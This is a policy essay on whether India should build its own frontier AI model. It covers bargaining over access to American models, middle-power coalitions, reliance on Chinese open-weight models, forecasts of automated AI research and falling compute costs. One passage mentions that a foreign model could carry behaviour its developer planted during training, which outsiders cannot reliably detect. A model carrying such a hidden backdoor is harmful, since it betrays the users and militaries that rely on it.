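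Now suppose India has its own model, worth 90. Access to Mythos would add only 10, less than it costs the American side to provide, so there would be no deal. India would still have 90 without paying for access. Its own model would make it better off by reducing its need for Mythos, but would give Washington no new reason to share.

The US government might even have become more cautious about giving India access to Mythos if India had a frontier developer, because that developer could use Mythos's answers to train its own model.

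The value of 90 is also generous. An Indian model could have been near the frontier by most measures and still been a poor substitute for Mythos, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 was in July.

Foreign companies improved India's alternatives during 2026 anyway. Kimi K3's successor, also open-weight, roughly matched Mythos 5 in British tests. CERT-In may be reluctant to use a Chinese model, but Milind Sharma argues that open-weight models running on Indian machines are safer to depend on than American services that Washington can switch off. The Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) describes competition among companies from several countries as a good outcome for India, even if none of them is Indian. More suppliers would make it harder for any one government to dictate terms.

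### Customers, engineers and testers

India already has a market that AI companies want. Waslekar and colleagues argue that a customer of its size has "tremendous power" over trade in advanced models, if it is willing to resist pressure from large companies. They would require a report on national-security risks for every model, Indian or imported. In *Sovereignty vs Safety*, Manisha Sharma suggests that India require developers to disclose a model's risks and their safety plans before launching it there. She thinks India would find it hard to impose charges on foreign AI companies by itself, but could do more with other middle powers.

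Disclosure is a realistic demand because it adds little expense for frontier developers, who already prepare much of the same material for European regulators. India would find it harder to get developers to accept a more expensive demand, because many of its very large number of users pay little or nothing. Blocking a popular American model would also hurt the Indian companies that build on it.

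India's market gives it more influence over companies than over the American government. When Washington ordered restrictions in June, Anthropic cut off paying customers worldwide, and India's importance as a market could not have prevented that. In 2008 India's market did influence governments, because they wanted reactor contracts for their own companies. Washington has a similar interest in selling AI to India, but it is evidently willing to put security first.

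India's engineers give it less leverage. Arun says that India produces about 1.5 million new engineers a year, second only to China's 2 million, but that most of the best emigrate. Xavier, in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, notes that Indian talent is deeply embedded in the global technology industry. The Indian government can't threaten to withdraw people who have chosen to work in California, but it could offer some of them a reason to return, such as work testing models.

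Britain shows that good testers can get a country early access to a frontier model. Its AI Security Institute, which does not build frontier models, was the only foreign organisation among Mythos's first 40 users. Anthropic also announced that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. When developers cite an organisation's tests, that organisation gains some influence over what counts as dangerous. But Britain also had close intelligence ties with the United States, so India could not expect the same treatment just by hiring as many people.

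India could afford to match the British institute's yearly budget, which is less than the amount the government cut from its estimate of the IndiaAI Mission's spending for 2025–26. Lalitagauri Kulkarni, writing in Business Standard, wants India to build the capacity to decide when models are safe enough for Indian conditions. Indian testers could start with the risks that foreign testers know least about, such as attacks on India's payments network or fraud in Indian languages. India's institute still lacks a formal constitution.

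Testing would give India early knowledge of what new models can do, though not a veto over anyone's model. That knowledge would last longer than one model's lead because testers can apply the same skills to the next model.

### A laboratory shared by middle powers

Mark Brakel thinks India should stop trying to compete alone. He is director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. In an interview in Punam Singh (2026), *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*, he proposes that India, Brazil, South Korea and France pool their money and build a model together. He gives the example of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly. He expects such a model to be used for things like health care and private tuition, and to let its owners keep control of their data.

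The investment figures support pooling money with South Korea. Waslekar and colleagues estimate that the two countries together would invest about $167 billion in AI and related technologies over five years, eight times India's share and nearly half of China's total. Most of that is private or committed elsewhere, but if a tenth went to a joint laboratory, it would have about $3.3 billion a year. That is far more than Sarvam can spend but small compared with the American companies' budgets. The case for pooling also applies within India, where, according to the Carnegie Endowment, 1,700 firms have raised $5.5 billion since 2024, which averages about $3 million each.

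If India shared ownership of a frontier model with three other governments, the four together would be harder to ignore than India alone. But India would need its partners' consent to publish the model, hold it back or trade access to it, and their interests differ. South Korea, for example, is an American ally with its own companies to promote, and France has Mistral. CERN avoids most such disputes because its discoveries have little immediate commercial or military value.

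Speed is another difficulty. Sundeep Waslekar's 2025 essay *India's AI Gambit*, which preceded the longer paper of the same name, proposed an international AI laboratory modelled on ITER, the fusion reactor that India and six other partners are building in France. They signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect to begin research operations in 2034. An AI laboratory that moved at anything like that pace would never reach the frontier.

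A coalition of countries could bargain without training a joint model. If India, Brazil and South Korea asked for the same disclosures before a launch, a developer could prepare one set of documents for all three, and would lose three markets by refusing. This would take some diplomacy, but the countries could begin before any of them had a frontier developer.

### Whether a stronger voice would ask for stronger rules

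A government with a national developer to protect may use its influence to weaken safety rules, as France did for Mistral. India would have a similar motive, since it has put public money into its developers. It is already wary of strict general rules. In November, sources in the IT ministry (MeitY) said that tighter rules suited some high-risk sectors, but "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone".

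India could currently support very strict limits on frontier models without constraining its own developers. In a 2025 essay, Waslekar proposes that India lead a campaign for a global cap of 10²⁸ FLOP on training. He calls this an inverse of the NPT, because it would restrict the few leaders instead of everyone else. He wrote that the cap was 100,000 times the compute Indian models then used. By the estimate given earlier, it is still about 13,500 times what Sarvam-105B, India's best-known model, used. An Indian developer at the frontier would be much closer to the cap, and New Delhi would have to weigh the safety benefits against the company's plans.

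A national developer can also make a government take the risks more seriously, as may have happened in China after DeepSeek's breakthrough. A government that hears from engineers what their model can do has less reason to dismiss the risks as speculation. And a developer that already spends money on careful testing may want its rivals to have to do the same.

India's nuclear record suggests which rules it would favour. After 1998 it tightened its export controls and joined groups that restrict the spread of weapons technology, but it refused any binding limit on its own tests. If it had a frontier model, it might similarly accept shared testing standards and help keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, but reject a cap that stopped Indian companies from catching up with the leaders. It would find limits on open weights hardest to accept, because Sarvam publishes its models and India has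 promoted wide access to AI. Yet other governments would probably want India to withhold the weights of a dangerous model more than they would want any other concession.

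## The argument that an Indian frontier model would matter little

An Indian frontier model might change little for any of three independent reasons. People may already be able to download a model nearly as good. India may prefer to spread useful applications rather than compete with the leading laboratories. An Indian developer may also arrive too late, after those laboratories have built AI that does its own research.

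### Redundancy

The redundancy argument has three premises:

1. Anyone can already download strong open-weight models, most of them Chinese.
2. An Indian frontier model would do much the same things as those models.
3. What users and attackers can do depends on how good the available models are, not on who made them.

The first premise is easy to support. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls China's AI ecosystem "heavily open-weight", and the best open models trail the closed ones by only months. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Indian companies can also use Sarvam's new service, Token Factory, to rent foreign models that run on chips in India.

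The third premise is sound for attackers, who have no reason to prefer an Indian model unless it is better overall or at writing Indian languages. The premise is weaker for a bank or an army, which also cares whether it will get next year's version and can trust the supplier.

The more serious worry is that the supply of foreign models could be cut off. In June 2026, the US government's order to Anthropic showed how quickly foreigners can lose access to a closed model. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of an open model, but a government can stop its companies from publishing the next version. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning or restricting the export of 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that companies would have to register before exporting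 any of them. The rules would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data".

According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers the model itself or runs it on servers abroad. India would benefit more from having the models themselves, because a Chinese company can cut off an online service at any time and see the data that passes through it, whereas Indian companies can run downloaded weights on their own machines.

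There is no sign so far that the proposal has reduced the supply. Within a week, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained the right to publish their models and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The account also said that most AI technology would stay free to export.

An Indian frontier model would partly be insurance against losing access to new open models. Suppose Beijing stopped Chinese developers from releasing open models when these were six months behind the closed ones. Indian users would keep their copies, but a year later those copies would be eighteen months behind. India could store the best open weights as they appear and pay a team to keep training them, which would keep them from falling behind as quickly, at a small fraction of the cost of building a frontier model. American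 and European developers might also keep releasing open models.

The risk that a foreign model is untrustworthy is harder to guard against. The blogger achyut argues that if India's armed forces feed war plans and force positions into a foreign-built model, any flaw in the model or the software around it could expose that information. An Indian model would have flaws too, and keeping a model on isolated machines would prevent most leaks. The remaining danger is behaviour that the developer planted during training, which outsiders cannot yet reliably detect.

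A trusted model does not have to be a frontier model. *India's AI Middle Path Offers Lessons for Australia and New Zealand* (Atmakuri, 2026) advises middle powers to identify the sectors where dependence makes them vulnerable and keep control of data and models there, without trying to become self-sufficient. An Indian model below the frontier would be good enough for many public services. War-gaming and cyber defence are exceptions, because a weaker model puts its user at a disadvantage against an opponent with a better one.

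Foreign models may also be poorly suited to Indian languages. The rules for splitting text into tokens affect quality and cost. Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras, gives the example of the Hindi phrase *khel raha hai*, "is playing". If the rules separate *khel* from the rest, it may be harder for a model to recognise a continuous action. A large model can probably infer this from context. The effect on cost is more certain, since a sentence that takes twice as many tokens costs about twice as much to process.

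Indian developers have already made progress on Indian languages without reaching the frontier. In NDTV's *US, China Lead AI Race*, Saket Dandotia, co-founder of Onetab.ai, says that several Indian systems outperform much larger foreign models on Indian-language tests. Sarvam's own comparison supports him. The language objection is therefore a good reason to have Indian models, but a much weaker reason to have one at the frontier.

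The smallest languages might gain little even from a frontier model. A community worker who speaks Ho, a language of eastern India, told Shaastra that no translation model could help her find the Hindi word for *gein*, a kind of wild mushroom. Indian developers would face the same shortage of written Ho as Chinese developers.

The redundancy argument would fail if other countries stopped releasing open models, or if those models fell a year or more behind the closed ones, because an Indian frontier model with open weights would then be the best model anyone could download. The argument would also fail if Indian banks and ministries that had turned down free Chinese models adopted an Indian one of similar ability for the same work.

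### Intention

According to the intention argument, the government controls much of the money and computing power available to Indian developers, and it wants useful applications more than it wants the most capable model. If that preference lasts, India is unlikely to build a frontier model, and even if a company built one, the government would not pay for the ever larger models needed to stay competitive.

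Abhishek Singh, as head of the IndiaAI Mission, stated this position most plainly shortly before the February 2026 summit, when he told the Hindustan Times that India was not in the race for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). Sejal Sharma (2026), who wrote the article, adds that the priority was systems that work for the whole population rather than trillion-parameter models.

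In an interview with Voice&Data, Singh said that about 900 million Indians go online, but some 500 million of them make no meaningful use of online services, often because these require English or typing. He would judge success by whether these people start using such services by voice in their own languages, and he calls models, chips and datasets "means to an end".

Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, similarly says that discussions in the United States and China often revolve around superintelligence, while India focuses on what AI can do today for farmers, patients and students (Lokmat Times, 2025). His example is a service that gives 16 million farmers crop advice in about twenty languages.

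Some developers agree. In exchange4media's *BharatGPT Founder's Warning*, Ankush Sabharwal, whose company makes BharatGPT, says he is "not in race anyways" and prefers smaller, specialised models. Given the cost, the Takshashila Institution doubts that India can build every layer of AI technology itself. It recommends open-source models, practical uses and wide adoption instead.

Sarvam's plans are the best evidence against the intention argument. In July 2026 the company announced the kind of trillion-parameter model that Sharma said India was not chasing. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) lists the model's intended uses as coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and industrial 3D printing, and says small models can't do this work.

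Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan also rejects the idea that India can simply use what others build. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026, he warned that the country could become a "digital colony". He said India now exports data and imports intelligence, just as it once exported cotton and imported cloth. In his account, Indian users' questions go abroad and help train foreign models, which then improve and attract more Indian users.

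Raghavan has a commercial interest in this warning, since Sarvam opened Token Factory to developers on the same day. The warning also isn't by itself a reason to build a frontier model, because running foreign open-weight models in India can keep users' questions from going abroad too. But Raghavan noted that India has more ChatGPT users than any other country, which suggests that many Indians will choose a foreign service if they find it better. To win those users back, an Indian developer would need a model about as good. So even a government that cared only about applications could have a reason to want an Indian model near the frontier.

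Singh's position is less one-sided than his remark about the race suggests. He told Voice&Data that India would remain dependent on foreign foundation models without its own. Debjani Ghosh, a former president of the industry association Nasscom, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that choosing between frontier research and spreading applications is the wrong debate, because India needs both.

The most important question is who would pay for an Indian frontier model. Dandotia estimates that training one competitive model takes months on more than 10,000 H100-class chips and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Sarvam could do this only with a great deal of public money or a rich investor. The government has so far spread its subsidised computing over more than 200 projects, in line with its applications-first policy. But it could reverse that policy in a single budget, and might do so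 in response to another American cut-off like June's.

The policy also contains little about misuse. A model that designs useful proteins for drug companies may help someone else design a toxin, even if the government funded the model to improve health care.

If the government or a conglomerate such as Reliance committed several hundred million dollars to training a single general-purpose model, that would refute the intention argument, because India would then be trying to reach the frontier, whatever officials had said before. If Sarvam finished its trillion-parameter model and then concentrated on cheap voice services instead of starting a successor, the argument would look stronger.

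### Timing

The timing argument also has three premises:

1. AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will arrive within a year or two.
2. The developers that have it will pull away from everyone else, or make the most important decisions before others can catch up.
3. No Indian developer will reach the frontier before then.

Sarvam's distance from the frontier makes the third premise likely if the first is true. The first depends on forecasts, which differ widely.

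Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They define it roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

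Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then project the trend using several methods, most of which give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

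An acceleration like this would leave followers further behind. Suppose an Indian developer is a year behind and continues at the old pace, while the leaders move 1.7 times as fast. After another year, it would be behind by about 20 months of progress at the old pace. It could speed up by using the leaders' released models in its own research. But the leaders have better unreleased models, and the US government could restrict access to the released ones.

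There are reasons to doubt the 2027 date. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and say it may contain errors. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

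Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that his median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a later milestone than replacing AI researchers, so the two dates are not directly comparable. Erdil gives a probability of about 20% to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the November update, puts it above 50%.

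Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself without many more chips. In a "software-only singularity", AI finds far more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power, and each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to think it very likely. If he is right, an Indian developer may have more than a decade to catch up, provided someone keeps paying for its chips.

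Even if automated AI researchers arrive in 2027, the leaders might not keep their advantage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights. The stolen knowledge might then spread further, although India would still need the computing power to use it. The leaders might also agree to slow down, as Lifland and colleagues urge, and a long slowdown would give followers time to catch up.

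The timing and redundancy arguments would conflict if the leaders pulled away and kept their best models to themselves. Open-weight models would then fall behind as well, so an Indian frontier model would be far from redundant but also much harder to build.

The timing argument would fail if the leading laboratories still depended on human researchers at the end of 2028. It would also fail if they had replaced those researchers but followers still kept within about six months of the leaders. METR's estimates should give an earlier indication. If its estimate of the acceleration due to AI stayed near 1.7 through 2027, the case for an imminent decisive period would be much weaker.

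### What falling costs do for a follower

India could arguably wait for frontier AI to become cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. According to Sarvam, Sarvam-105B scored 78.7% on the same test in February 2026, so developers behind the frontier can match the scores of older leading models fairly soon.

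These are the costs of running a model. To see how falling costs would affect competition, suppose that the cost of building one falls just as fast. Suppose also that a leader has $130 million a year to spend, the cost of today's best performance, and a follower has $10 million. The last three rows of the table show how much performance each budget would buy, measured by what that performance would cost today.

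| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of today's best performance | $130 million | $10 million | $0.8 million |
| What the follower's budget buys | $10 million | $130 million | $1.7 billion |
| What the leader's budget buys | $130 million | $1.7 billion | $22 billion |
| The same, if the leader's budget quadruples every year | $130 million | $6.8 billion | $352 billion |

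The follower reaches today's best performance in a year. The leader's budget will still buy 13 times as much as the follower's by then, so the follower stays a year behind as long as neither budget changes.

But the leaders' budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the leader's budget quadruples every year and the follower's stays the same, the follower is 12 months behind after one year and about 16 months behind after two. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026, about eight times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

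The calculation understates how far behind the follower would be, because training costs probably fall more slowly than running costs. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. At that rate, and ignoring cheaper chips, a follower with a thirteenth of the leader's budget would be about two and a half years behind.

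Roodman and Bye also find that running costs fall more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers may charge a premium at first, until competition pushes prices down. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which doesn't help a follower build a comparable model.

Frontier developers also compete with followers at the cheap end of the market. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that made the science test so cheap, came from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that frontier developers' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance, and therefore thinks open models threaten these developers less than it appears.

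Falling costs therefore matter most where a fixed level of ability is enough. An AI tutor that explains algebra well in Marathi stays useful after better ones appear elsewhere, and a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon stays dangerous even when it is two years behind the leading models. An Indian developer could reach either level without catching up with the leading developers.
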